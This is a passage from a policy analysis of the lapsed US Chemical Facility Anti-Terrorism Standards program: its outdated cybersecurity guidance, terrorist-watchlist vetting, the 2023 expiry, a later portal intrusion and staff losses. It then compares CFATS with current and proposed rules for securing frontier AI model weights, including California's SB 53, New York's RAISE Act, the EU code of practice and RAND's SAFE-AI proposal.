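The 2009 guidance, which supplied the detail, became outdated much faster. In 2020, GAO found that DHS had not reviewed or updated it for more than ten years and had no process for doing so. Meanwhile, companies had begun to use cloud computing and to connect their industrial controls to their office networks, which gave attackers a new way in. In 2014, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a widely used cybersecurity framework, and DHS compared its guidance with it. DHS found no significant gaps but identified some possible additions,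 such as protecting removable media and controlling changes to how systems are set up. By 2020, it had not added them to the guidance.

An outcome-based rule can go stale because its goal stays the same while the standard for meeting it slowly falls behind current threats. For example, a company could write a plan that would stop the attacks of 2009, DHS could approve it, and inspectors could later judge the site by that plan and by published guidance that is just as old. This is harder to notice than an obsolete prescriptive rule, which names equipment that nobody buys any more, because a goal like "deter cyber sabotage" never looks out of date.

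The weakness affected some facilities more than others. Officials estimated in 2020 that computers played a minimal part in controlling or protecting the chemicals at 76 percent of facilities, a larger part at 20 percent, and a significant part at 4 percent, or roughly 130 facilities. Two industry associations told GAO that their larger members had moved beyond the DHS guidance to newer standards. Smaller companies were more likely to rely on the old guidance, so it probably did the most harm at medium-sized sites with modern control systems and no cybersecurity specialists.

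Inspectors were also less able to test computer security than physical security. GAO's auditors watched inspectors try key cards on the door of a chemical storage building to check that the cards kept unauthorized people out. But inspectors did not run penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break into a network, because they were afraid of disrupting the plant. They could ask staff to demonstrate that a control worked, but the company could refuse if this conflicted with its policies, and inspectors would then review documents instead. Their caution is understandable, since a control system crash at a chemical plant can be dangerous. However, it made a successful inspection weaker evidence of a site's computer security than of its physical security.

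DHS could have fixed the guidance more easily than the regulation, because the guidance was not binding. ISCD updated its internal handbooks for inspectors, but these were not meant to help companies choose their defenses. Harrell complained that whenever Congress renewed the program without changes, people acknowledged that the standards needed modernizing, but DHS then failed to modernize them. He said the program also did not adequately address insider threats and drones.

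### Checking people against the terrorist watchlist

The Personnel Surety Program was the government's main contribution to the problem of insiders. Companies could check an employee's identity and criminal record themselves, but only the government could check the terrorist watchlist, a list of people whom it has identified as having some link to terrorism. The program covered employees and unescorted visitors with access to restricted areas or critical assets. A company could choose from four ways to comply:

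- **Direct vetting:** the company sent names, dates of birth and similar details to CISA.
- **Other DHS programs:** the company relied on vetting that another part of DHS already did, for example for drivers who carry hazardous materials.
- **Electronic verification:** the company used an electronic check of the federal identity card for transportation workers.
- **Visual verification:** the company looked at a credential from a federal program that regularly checks its holders against the watchlist.

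CISA warned that the visual check was less secure, because a person looking at a badge may not notice that it is fake or that the government has revoked it.

Vetting did not begin until December 2015, when it covered only the highest-risk facilities, and CISA extended it to all high-risk facilities in July 2019. Companies could not use the vetting program for about half of the time that CFATS was in force.

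According to a DHS letter printed in GAO's 2026 report, CISA vetted approximately 500,000 people and identified 13 on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. CISA spent about $500,000 a year on the program for about eight years. That total of $4 million works out to roughly $308,000 per match and $8 per person vetted. The cost per person may be lower, because 500,000 was also the number of people under continuous vetting when the program ended, and more people may have been vetted over the years as names were added and removed. These figures exclude what companies spent on collecting the information.

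A watchlist match does not prove that someone was planning an attack. The watchlist records suspicion, and a person can have a link to terrorism without having committed a crime or intending to misuse a chemical. GAO does not report what happened to the 13 people, including whether they lost their access, or whether the authorities were already watching them. The matches therefore do not show that the program stopped any terrorist attacks.

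The small number of matches doesn't show that the program wasted money either. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful insider attack would cause $1 billion of harm. The $4 million would then have been worth spending if the vetting had at least a 1 in 250 chance of preventing one such attack over the eight years. The vetting may also have deterred some people with terrorist links from seeking jobs at these facilities, and they would not appear among the 13. Given its low cost, the vetting was probably good value, but this is a judgment about plausible risks, and the 13 matches don't prove it.

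### Why the absence of attacks settles little

Wulf argued in 2019 that better security had made attacks harder and was a "significant deterrent" to terrorists. The lack of a successful attack on a regulated facility is consistent with that claim, but a much weaker program might have had the same record.

Suppose that without CFATS there would have been a 4 percent chance of a major attack each year. The chance of no major attack during the program's 16 years would then have been about 52 percent (0.96^16). If CFATS halved the yearly risk, that chance would have been about 72 percent, only about 1.4 times as high. Someone who thought at the start that CFATS was equally likely to halve the risk or to do nothing should therefore, after 16 years without a major attack, put the chance that it worked at about 58 percent.

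If attacks are rarer than this, the years without one are even weaker evidence. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, the same calculation raises a person's confidence from 50 percent to only about 52 percent. The evidence would be strong only if attacks had been common beforehand. With a yearly risk of 25 percent, 16 years without an attack would be very unlikely unless something had changed, but the change might have been in the terrorists' plans rather than the facilities' security.

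Deterrence makes the question even harder to answer, because a terrorist who gives up on a well-guarded plant may abandon the attack altogether or may choose another target, such as an exempt water treatment works or a crowded street. The regulated facilities would look equally safe in both cases, but the public would gain much less in the second.

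## Why did the program lapse, and what happened afterwards?

CFATS ended because the law was written to expire unless both chambers of Congress renewed it by a set date, and they missed that date. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, and the main chemical trade associations wanted it to continue, but one senator's objection the day before the deadline blocked the renewal. Congress never decided that the program had failed. It had already missed one such deadline ten years earlier.

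### Renewal after renewal

After Section 550's original end date in 2009, Congress kept the program running by adding extensions to spending bills. Shea lists six extensions between March 2013 and December 2014, including one that lasted three days and another that lasted two.

The authority for CFATS had also expired on 4 October 2013, after Congress failed to agree on a spending bill and the federal government partly shut down. In *Expiration of Chemical Security Requirements*, a memo to fellow Democrats, Representative Henry Waxman of California (2013) wrote that inspectors had stopped visiting facilities, and that companies no longer had to submit security plans or carry out the ones they had. DHS had started its first compliance inspection only a few weeks before. The next stopgap law restored the program on 17 October, 13 days after it expired. A spokesman for the American Chemistry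 Council was therefore wrong when he told Axios after the 2023 lapse that "this has never happened before".

The 2014 act gave the program four years of stability. After that, as CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes* records, the extensions became irregular again:

| Date of law | Type of law | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2014 | Separate act | January 2019 |
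| 18 January 2019 | Separate act | April 2020 |
| 27 March 2020 | Coronavirus relief act | 23 July 2020 |
| 22 July 2020 | Separate act | 27 July 2023 |

The July 2020 extension became law one day before the program would have expired. Short renewals made planning difficult for companies, which might have to decide on a ten-year investment in cameras without knowing whether the rule that prompted it would last another two years.

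Congress did very little review of the program in 2023, although an expiry date is supposed to prompt a review before a program continues. The House bill, H.R. 4470, changed only the year in which the program would end. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2023* (2023), Representative Donald Payne of New Jersey said that Democrats had offered ten modest amendments in committee, on subjects such as training inspectors and sharing information with first responders, and that Republicans had rejected them all. Payne said Republicans did not disagree with the substance but feared that any change would complicate matters in the Senate.

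### Paul's objection

Representative Laurel Lee of Florida introduced H.R. 4470 on 6 July 2023, three weeks before the deadline. As introduced, the bill would have moved the expiry date to 30 September 2025, the end of the federal budget year. Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS and Congress* (2023) pointed out that Congress could then have attached further extensions to spending bills, which it has to pass. The version that reached the House floor kept the expiry date in late July instead of moving it to the end of the budget year. The House passed it on 25 July, which left the Senate two days to act.

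Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, who chaired the Senate homeland security committee, preferred a five-year extension, but on 26 July he asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, the senior Republican on Peters's committee, objected. The ordinary procedure takes much longer, and the Senate was busy with the annual defense bill and about to leave for its August recess.

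Paul gave several reasons, recorded in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). One was that companies would protect themselves anyway. Paul said that before 2001, owners insured expensive plants and insurers required a fence. That fits CISA's finding that many facilities already had fences and alarms when the rules took effect. But it does not address the original case for regulation, that much of the harm from an attack would fall on other people.

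Paul also complained that, since Congress last renewed the program, the committee had held no hearing on whether it worked. Peters did not dispute this on the floor. It was probably Paul's best point, given how little anyone had measured the program's effectiveness in 16 years.

Paul also argued that regulation protects large companies from new competitors that cannot afford compliance staff. CISA's figures work out to roughly half a million dollars per regulated facility over ten years, a serious expense for a small distributor. Trade associations representing both small and large companies wanted the program renewed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. Their support doesn't fully answer his argument, since their members are already in the market and might benefit from rules that keep others out. But Paul did not name any company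 that the rules had kept out.

Finally, Paul overstated GAO's 2021 findings when he said it had found "much of this program to be duplicative." According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), GAO found that six other federal programs duplicated some CFATS requirements for certain facilities. In the same report, GAO also found possible gaps, because the law exempted some kinds of facilities from CFATS.

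Despite these objections, Paul offered to let the program continue if the Senate attached his Duplication Scoring Act, which would require checking every new proposal for overlap with existing programs. Peters's committee had approved the act earlier that year, but Peters said it needed more work and other committees had concerns. He did not want the program to expire over "a completely unrelated bill" and objected to Paul's version. Paul then objected to the version without the act.

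Either senator could therefore have saved the program that day by giving way. Paul was more responsible for connecting the two bills, but the expiry date made the tactic possible. Blocking a bill would have left a permanent program in place, but because CFATS was temporary, anyone who could delay the Senate for two days could end it or demand something in return for its survival.

Peters and Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma, a Republican sponsor of the five-year bill, were still looking for a deal on 27 July. Paul told Bloomberg Government that "nobody will notice" the lapse, because companies had had 20 years to strengthen their security and would not "run out and tear down their fence". Representative Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the senior Democrat on the House committee, called the Senate's failure "reprehensible" but also blamed the committee's Republican leaders for starting late.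 The committee's chairman, Mark Green of Tennessee, had asked GAO to study what would happen if CFATS ended, and said he guessed they would now find out from the lapse itself.

### What stopped on 28 July 2023

From that day, companies no longer had to report their chemicals, accept inspections, or follow the security plans they had written and the government had approved. CISA could only encourage them to keep their security in place, as it did in a notice on its website, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*. The agency canceled upcoming inspections and moved its roughly 100 inspectors to ChemLock, a voluntary program that gives free advice and training to any facility with dangerous chemicals.

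The government also stopped checking names against the terrorist watchlist. Companies could still run ordinary background checks and have guards look at federal identity cards, but CISA could no longer confirm that the cards were valid.

Paul was probably right that companies would keep their fences, which they had already paid for. The Congressional Research Service pointed to running costs instead. Sensors and cameras need trained people to watch them and respond to alarms, and a company could now stop paying those people without a visitor noticing from outside the gate.

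The lapse also interrupted an attempt to modernize the program. Kelly Murray, who was in charge of chemical security at CISA, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023) that the agency had been planning to propose stronger standards for physical and computer security.

### CISA's estimates of the gap

Four months after the lapse, Murray published estimates of what the country had lost. They were projections from the program's earlier monthly averages:

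- Without the usual 160 inspections a month, hundreds of security gaps had probably gone unidentified.
- It had been vetting 9,000 names a month, so companies had made decisions about access for some 36,000 people without a watchlist check.
- At least 200 more facilities had probably acquired dangerous chemicals that needed better protection.

The first two are reasonable estimates of the work CISA did not do, but they are less reliable as estimates of harm, because some companies would have found their own security gaps and nearly all of the 36,000 people would have passed the check. CISA was also campaigning to get its program back. If the old rates had continued, by late November 2026 the agency would have carried out about 6,400 more inspections and vetted about 360,000 more names.

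Murray went further and wrote that CISA "likely would have identified" someone with terrorist links during those four months. A rough check against the 13 matches that DHS later reported suggests that "likely" is defensible, but only narrowly. At one match per 38,000 people, 36,000 checks would have had about a 60 percent chance of producing at least one. If the 13 matches are instead spread evenly over the seven and a half years of vetting, the chance of at least one in any four months is only about 43 percent. That figure is probably too low, because until 2019 CISA vetted people only at the highest-risk facilities.

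### The intrusion into the portal

After the program lapsed, the CSAT portal still held companies' Top-Screens, vulnerability assessments, security plans, and user accounts, along with the personal details of people companies had submitted for watchlist checks. In January 2024, an intruder had access to part of the system for several days. CISA (2024) described the incident in a letter to companies that June.

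CISA took the portal offline on 26 January, the day it noticed the activity. Its investigation found no evidence that the intruder had copied any data or reached the rest of the system, and the records were encrypted.

In April, DHS had sent Congress a less reassuring notice, which Senator Grassley (2025) later attached to a letter asking CISA for more answers. DHS wrote that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence", because it had limited visibility inside an "antiquated" system. A system that records little may not show what an intruder did, so the lack of evidence of theft does less to show that nothing was stolen. DHS rated the risk to the people concerned as moderate and had not yet identified the intruder.

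The vetting records covered 506,191 people. Every record included a full name and date of birth, and nearly all included gender. Fewer than 6 percent included a place of birth, and fewer than 1 percent included other details such as passport numbers.

DHS's notice focused on these personal data and said that much of the other information in the portal might be publicly available. That is hard to reconcile with CISA's secrecy rules, which required companies to lock their vulnerability assessments in a safe. Each assessment described the weak points of one site, and the portal held thousands of them. If the intruder read them, the damage could be greater than the loss of half a million names and birthdays.

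CISA sent notification letters on 20 June, almost five months after discovering the intrusion, but it could not write to most of the people it had vetted because it had never had authority to collect their addresses. It asked the companies either to notify these people or to pass on their contact details, but stressed that both were voluntary and that it would not pay for the work.

The missing addresses would have been a problem even if CFATS had still been in force, but the lapse made it harder to solve. CISA no longer regulated the companies that had the addresses and could only ask for their help. It is unclear whether the CFATS rules would have let CISA order companies to notify people, but an agency that inspected those companies regularly would have had more influence over them.

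### The staff leave

At first, CISA retained most of its chemical security staff. Congress kept the program's funding in the 2024 budget in case it renewed the law, according to the consultancy ALL4. GAO counted 214 people working on chemical security in September 2024, 14 months after the lapse. A year later there were 52, excluding employees on leave who were about to depart.

| CISA division | September 2024 | September 2025 |
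|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure Security (facility assessments and information on threats) | 71 | 28 |
| Integrated Operations (intelligence and coordination) | 143 | 24 |
| Total | 214 | 52 |

The number of authorized posts fell much less, from 224 to 207, so most of the departures left authorized posts vacant. They were part of a wider reduction of the federal workforce in 2025, in which the government offered employees incentives to resign. The lapse may have made these jobs more vulnerable, but it was not the only cause of the vacancies.

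The administration also wanted to reduce the posts. Its budget proposal for fiscal year 2026, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026), would have cut $40 million and the equivalent of 178 full-time staff because CFATS had expired. It would also have eliminated ChemLock. According to the blog, President Trump had already proposed ending CFATS in 2020.

CISA started ChemLock as a pilot in 2021 and expanded it after the lapse, but the program was much smaller by the time GAO reported in September 2026. It had stopped most on-site assessments and no longer sent inspectors to help individual facilities, though it still offered training and cybersecurity guidance. Murray had warned in 2023 that ChemLock, even with its full staff, was "in no way a replacement" for CFATS.

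Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. One described a fire that spread from an illegal campfire outside its facility to the perimeter fence. Its CISA contact had quickly brought together the police, the fire department, a hazardous materials team, social services and the railroad that owned the neighboring land. The company said it would not have known how to arrange this alone. GAO interviewed only six companies and three associations, so their experience may not be typical, but the example shows that an inspector could help a facility coordinate with outside organizations as well as check its security.

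Nobody knows how the lapse affected security. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effects. It is hard to establish how secure facilities were in 2023 because the old inspection data are no longer reliable, and it is hard to know how secure they are now without inspections. CISA finished a draft assessment of risks to the chemical industry in February 2025, but put it on hold while the administration reviewed its policy on critical infrastructure. The last completed assessment dates from 2015.

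This leaves Paul's prediction only partly tested. The companies did notice the lapse and told GAO that losing the watchlist checks was their most serious problem. It is unknown whether they let their physical security decline.

### The dispute over voluntary vetting

GAO recommended in 2026 that CISA find a way for companies to voluntarily have people vetted, and that it ask Congress for new authority if necessary. GAO suggested that companies might again use other federal vetting programs, such as the one for transportation workers, and that CISA could limit the size of any new program.

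CISA officials agreed that the gap posed significant risks, but they saw practical difficulties with a voluntary program. It might attract far more facilities than CFATS had covered, and the number could change from year to year. The officials had not formally assessed whether CISA's general responsibility for the chemical sector gave it the legal authority to run such a program.

DHS rejected the recommendation. It said that collecting personal information voluntarily would raise significant legal, privacy, compliance and resource problems. It would have to protect the data and give people a way to challenge mistakes. The department argued that its existing help to companies, including ChemLock, was sufficient. It asked GAO to close the recommendation as implemented, but GAO left it open.

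The privacy concern is serious, particularly after the 2024 intrusion, although DHS did not mention that in its reply. Someone wrongly matched to the watchlist could lose a job, and a voluntary program might have no clear rules for appeals. But these are reasons to design vetting carefully or to ask Congress for a proper legal basis. The claim that ChemLock already meets the recommendation is much weaker, because ChemLock gives companies no way to check a name against the watchlist.

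### Attempts to bring CFATS back

Congress did not renew the program in September 2023, though Axios had expected in August that it would because support was so broad. In 2024, the chairs of two Senate committees were considering amendments to the annual defense bill and other ways to restore CFATS, according to ALL4. Representative Garbarino of New York drafted an amendment to a homeland security spending bill that would have set aside $70 million to run the program. The money would have been useful only if Congress also restored the program's legal authority.

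Industry groups kept asking for the program's return. In *Congress Must Act*, the American Chemistry Council emphasized two services that companies valued, watchlist checks and help with cyber threats. These efforts had not succeeded by September 2026, when GAO still described the program as discontinued. Revival has probably become harder, since Congress would now have to pay to rebuild an inspection force as well as pass a law.

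A similar deadlock has developed over the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods in spending bills. Long-term renewal has support in both parties, but Paul, who now chairs the Senate committee, has blocked it, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. Peters calls Paul "the impediment". This time Paul wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

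The two cases show how an expiry date can give one legislator power over a law that most others support. Both involve the same senator, so they do not prove that the same will happen to every security law with an expiry date. The information-sharing law has fared better so far because Congress has kept attaching it to spending bills, as it once did with CFATS. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" among those already taking part, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from joining them.

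## What must frontier AI developers do now, and what would a CFATS-style law add?

American law written for frontier AI developers mainly requires them to publish how they protect their models and to follow what they publish. No official approves the plan or checks whether it works. The European Union asks for more. In 2025 the research organization RAND outlined an American law that would go much further. It would include tiers, security plans and inspections similar to those of CFATS, and government hackers would test the defenses.

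### What there is to protect

A thief would mainly want the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but the result is a set of files that anyone with a copy can run on other computers, without the developer's monitoring or limits on use. The developer may not notice the theft, because the original files stay in place.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND proposed five levels of security and defined each by the attacker it should stop:

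- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- **Level 3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **Level 4:** ordinary operations by the most capable hacking organizations, such as the intelligence agencies of major states.
- **Level 5:** the top-priority operations of the very best of those organizations.

The levels describe attacks to defend against, whereas DHS never defined an attack that every CFATS site had to withstand. A regulator could require Level 3 and let the developer work out how to reach it. The RAND researchers also suggested measures for each level, which a regulator could make mandatory instead.

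### The duties in December 2026

Four sets of rules matter most. They differ in what they ask of a developer and in who checks.

| Rules | Status | Publish security practices? | Reach a stated outcome? | Adopt named measures? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes | No | No | The Attorney General, by suing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes | No | No | A new state office; the Attorney General can sue |
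| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Act in force; code voluntary | At most a summary | Yes, "adequate" protection | Under the code, yes, or equivalents | The European Commission's AI Office |
| US federal framework of June 2026 | Voluntary | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public | The federal government |

California's law, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes their approach to ten subjects, including cybersecurity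 practices to secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

Under the revenue test, a start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money before it earned $500 million a year would not need a framework, even though its weights would be as attractive to a thief as a larger developer's. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model. CFATS had no revenue test, so a small distributor with enough of a dangerous chemical could end up in a high tier.

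New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, by the advocacy group ARI (2025), reports that this version required "reasonable" cybersecurity protections and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A court could have considered whether a developer's security was good enough. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor negotiated an amendment before signing the bill on 19 December 2025, then signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

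The amendment, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the earlier text and replaced it with rules close to California's. The clause on model weights matches California's word for word. New York therefore moved from a loose outcome-based standard to a duty to disclose.

New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer it. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years and share the cost of running the office. The office can also make rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

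The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure behind them. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs it must set a security goal naming the attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It must also adopt a list of security measures or alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

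This is the closest of the four to CFATS, although it is more prescriptive because the code names specific measures. A company that uses a different method has to show that it works as well, much as facilities did when they replaced a measure on the 2015 expedited list. The Commission's power to fine companies under these provisions was due to begin in August 2026.

The federal government's role is the hardest to describe. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare reported in October that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July. The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders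 cannot tell whether it asks companies to protect their model weights in any particular way.

### What the state laws leave to the developer

A California framework resembles a CFATS site security plan in that the company writes it and the government can penalize the company for not following it. But DHS had to approve each site security plan, and it compared the plan with the level of protection it expected for the facility's tier. California doesn't approve frameworks or set a minimum level of protection. A framework that promised little could satisfy the clause on weights, as long as it described the developer's practices honestly and the developer kept to them.

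The developer can also change its promises without permission, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. It may remove details from the published version to protect its cybersecurity, provided that it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years. These provisions are sensible, because the details of a company's defenses should not be public, but readers may be unable to judge the part of the framework that deals with theft.

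The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

California and New York require developers to report a "critical safety incident", but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". California's deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York shortens the normal limit to 72 hours. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a company's best model and used it quietly for research, neither state would require the company to report the theft, although the security practices are meant to prevent such thefts. Signatories to the EU code are expected to report serious cybersecurity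 breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

California protects certain employees who report violations or serious dangers. This could matter a great deal, since an employee who works on these risks may be the only person outside management who knows that the company is not following its framework.

The case for such a light law is that nobody yet knows enough to write a stricter one well. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that premature rules could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. It lets companies design their own safeguards, and the government is supposed to verify their claims.

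The statute relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. It gives officials no power to inspect a data center or test its defenses, and it requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

California has begun to do so. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditing on 9 September 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems. The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only those on it may carry out certain audits. The provisions Xinhua describes regulate auditors and do not require developers to hire one, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent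 audits, assessments* suggests that companies must now have audits.

### How RAND studied the alternatives

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, contains the most detailed proposal for a CFATS-style law. It compares American security regimes for chemicals, electricity, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, and government contractors. The text counts seven regimes, but one table lists eight.

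In early 2025 they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity community, mainly about which protections AI companies found hardest and where the government could help. Few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what help companies want than of how they would respond to regulation.

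Mitch and colleagues concluded from the comparison that a regime needs an organization with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Their evidence on verification is directly relevant to the state laws. The Department of Health and Human Services at first relied mostly on self-assessments to enforce its rules on health data. When it began auditing a sample of organizations, it found widespread noncompliance. The Department of Defense let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, and a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

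Independent tests also found that some of the automated scanning tools used for the payment card standard missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. These cases are a good reason to doubt promises that nobody checks. They don't show that AI companies are breaking their promises, and a published framework exposes a company to more scrutiny than a private form does.

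RAND acknowledged that it could not say which kind of regime produces the best security, because little public data exists on how well the regulated organizations resist attacks. The researchers could compare how regimes were designed, and sometimes how well organizations complied, but a company can comply with a weak rule and still be vulnerable to theft.

Mitch and colleagues also give CFATS rather thin treatment. They present it as an example of flexible standards that suit varied sites, and they mention GAO's criticism of the outdated cybersecurity guidance. In their comparison, they note the 2023 expiry below a table but do not discuss the backlog of unapproved plans. Their proposal therefore draws more on the design of CFATS than on its record.

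### The SAFE-AI proposal

RAND called its hypothetical regime Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI, or SAFE-AI. Congress would pass a law giving regulatory powers to a new AI Safety and Security Institute in the Department of Commerce. The institute would replace the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by voluntary agreement. A five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee major decisions and set the thresholds for three tiers.

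The tiers depend on the computing power used to train a model. The numbers are illustrations rather than firm recommendations:

| Tier | Training operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | Above 10^26 | Write a plan to meet both the baseline measures and the outcome-based standards; undergo regular audits and government penetration tests; report continuously |
| 2 (medium risk) | 10^23 to 10^26 | Write a plan to meet the baseline measures; undergo yearly audits |
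| 3 (low risk) | Below 10^23 | Register models, meet the baseline measures and certify compliance |

All covered developers would have to adopt the baseline measures, which would specify what to install and how. RAND suggests these could roughly match Level 3 on its scale and should draw on technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Those standards did not exist when RAND wrote. RAND compared the 126 measures for Levels 2 to 4 with five existing sets of standards and found gaps in several areas, including limits on how fast data can leave a system and monitoring of who uses the weights.

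Tier 1 developers would also have to meet outcome-based standards aimed at Levels 3 and 4, and would choose how to meet them. RAND's example is a standard that requires developers to prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from gaining unauthorized access to model weights, stealing them or tampering with them.

Suppose a company's weights take up two terabytes, and it limits the flow of data out of the system that holds them to one megabyte per second. A thief who had broken in would need about 23 days to copy everything over that connection, which gives the security team time to notice. Another company might rely more on hardware that protects the weights while the model is running. Both could argue in their plans that they meet the same standard, and the institute would have to judge whether they do.

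The process would resemble the one under CFATS. A developer would register its model through a secure portal, estimate the computing power used, and receive a tier. In Tiers 1 and 2, it could then have to assess the weaknesses in its systems, buildings, staff practices and supply chain, and write what RAND, like CFATS, calls a "site security plan". The institute would review the plan, approve it and inspect. Later inspections would include site visits, interviews with staff and executives, and comparisons of the plan with daily practice.

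Tier 3 has no lower limit, which a real law would need to fix. As it stands, a student who trained a small general-purpose model might have to register it and install protections against cybercrime syndicates. RAND says the law would cover selected developers of high-risk models, which is hard to reconcile with a bottom tier for low-risk ones. CFATS released more than 90 percent of the facilities that reported, and a similar release for AI developers would avoid much of this problem.

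### Tests, reports and penalties

SAFE-AI's largest addition to the CFATS model is penetration testing. Teams from the National Security Agency (NSA) or CISA would try to break into the company's systems and report the weaknesses they find to the institute. RAND notes that these teams already provide free services to defense contractors. CFATS inspectors avoided such testing because the tests might disrupt a chemical plant. The institute would learn more from a failed break-in than from a well-written plan, though a better attacker might still succeed.

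Developers would have 72 hours to report a significant security incident, such as unauthorized access, stolen data or a compromised critical system, even if nobody was hurt. They would also submit the results of regular vulnerability scans. Every quarter, they would summarize smaller incidents and report measures such as how long they took to detect and respond to an intrusion. Once a year, the institute would publish common weaknesses without naming companies.

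A company that failed an audit would first receive a corrective action plan. RAND gives 30 days as an example for critical failures and 90 for moderate ones, with monthly meetings to check progress. Fines would follow only if the company did not correct the problem:

| Violation | Example | Illustrative fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gaps in documents, late incident reports | $100,000 to $500,000 |
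| Significant | Repeated failure to adopt core protections | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failure, willful negligence | From $10 million, plus for instance $5 million a day |

These figures are far above the $25,000 a day that CFATS allowed. A critical violation that lasted 30 days would cost $160 million. But RAND would cap the total at a share of annual revenue, and it gives 2 percent as an example. At that rate, a company with revenue of $500 million would reach its $10 million cap on the first day, so the daily fine would add no pressure to fix the violation. A company with revenue of $20 billion would have a cap of $400 million, and its fine would keep rising for 78 days.

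The institute could also stop a developer from training or releasing frontier models until the developer fixed the problem, and it could publish the names of companies that did not comply.

### What matches CFATS and what is new

| Feature | CFATS | SAFE-AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Amount of a listed chemical | Computing power used in training | Same idea, different measure |
| Tiers | Four, from a risk score | Three, from computing power alone | Similar but simpler |
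| Assessment and plan | Required for high-risk sites | Could be required in Tiers 1 and 2 | Match |
| Government review | Approval after an inspection | Review, approval and inspection | Match |
| Standards | 18 outcomes; DHS could not insist on a particular measure | Baseline measures for all, outcomes for Tier 1 | Baseline is new |
| Testing | Equipment tests, no penetration tests | Government penetration tests | New |
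| Reporting | Significant incidents | Incidents within 72 hours, scans, quarterly reports | Much more extensive |
| Whistleblowers | Protected under the 2014 act | Protected | Match |
| Penalties | Orders, daily fines, closure | Corrective plans, larger fines, suspension | Similar but stronger |
| Publicity | Most details of sites and plans kept secret | Names of violators published | New |
| Watchlist checks on staff | Yes | Not part of the regime | Missing |

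SAFE-AI's mandatory baseline would let an inspector check whether a required protection was missing, whereas CFATS reviewers had to judge each site as a whole. Inspectors would need judgment mainly to assess the Tier 1 outcomes, which would apply to few companies.

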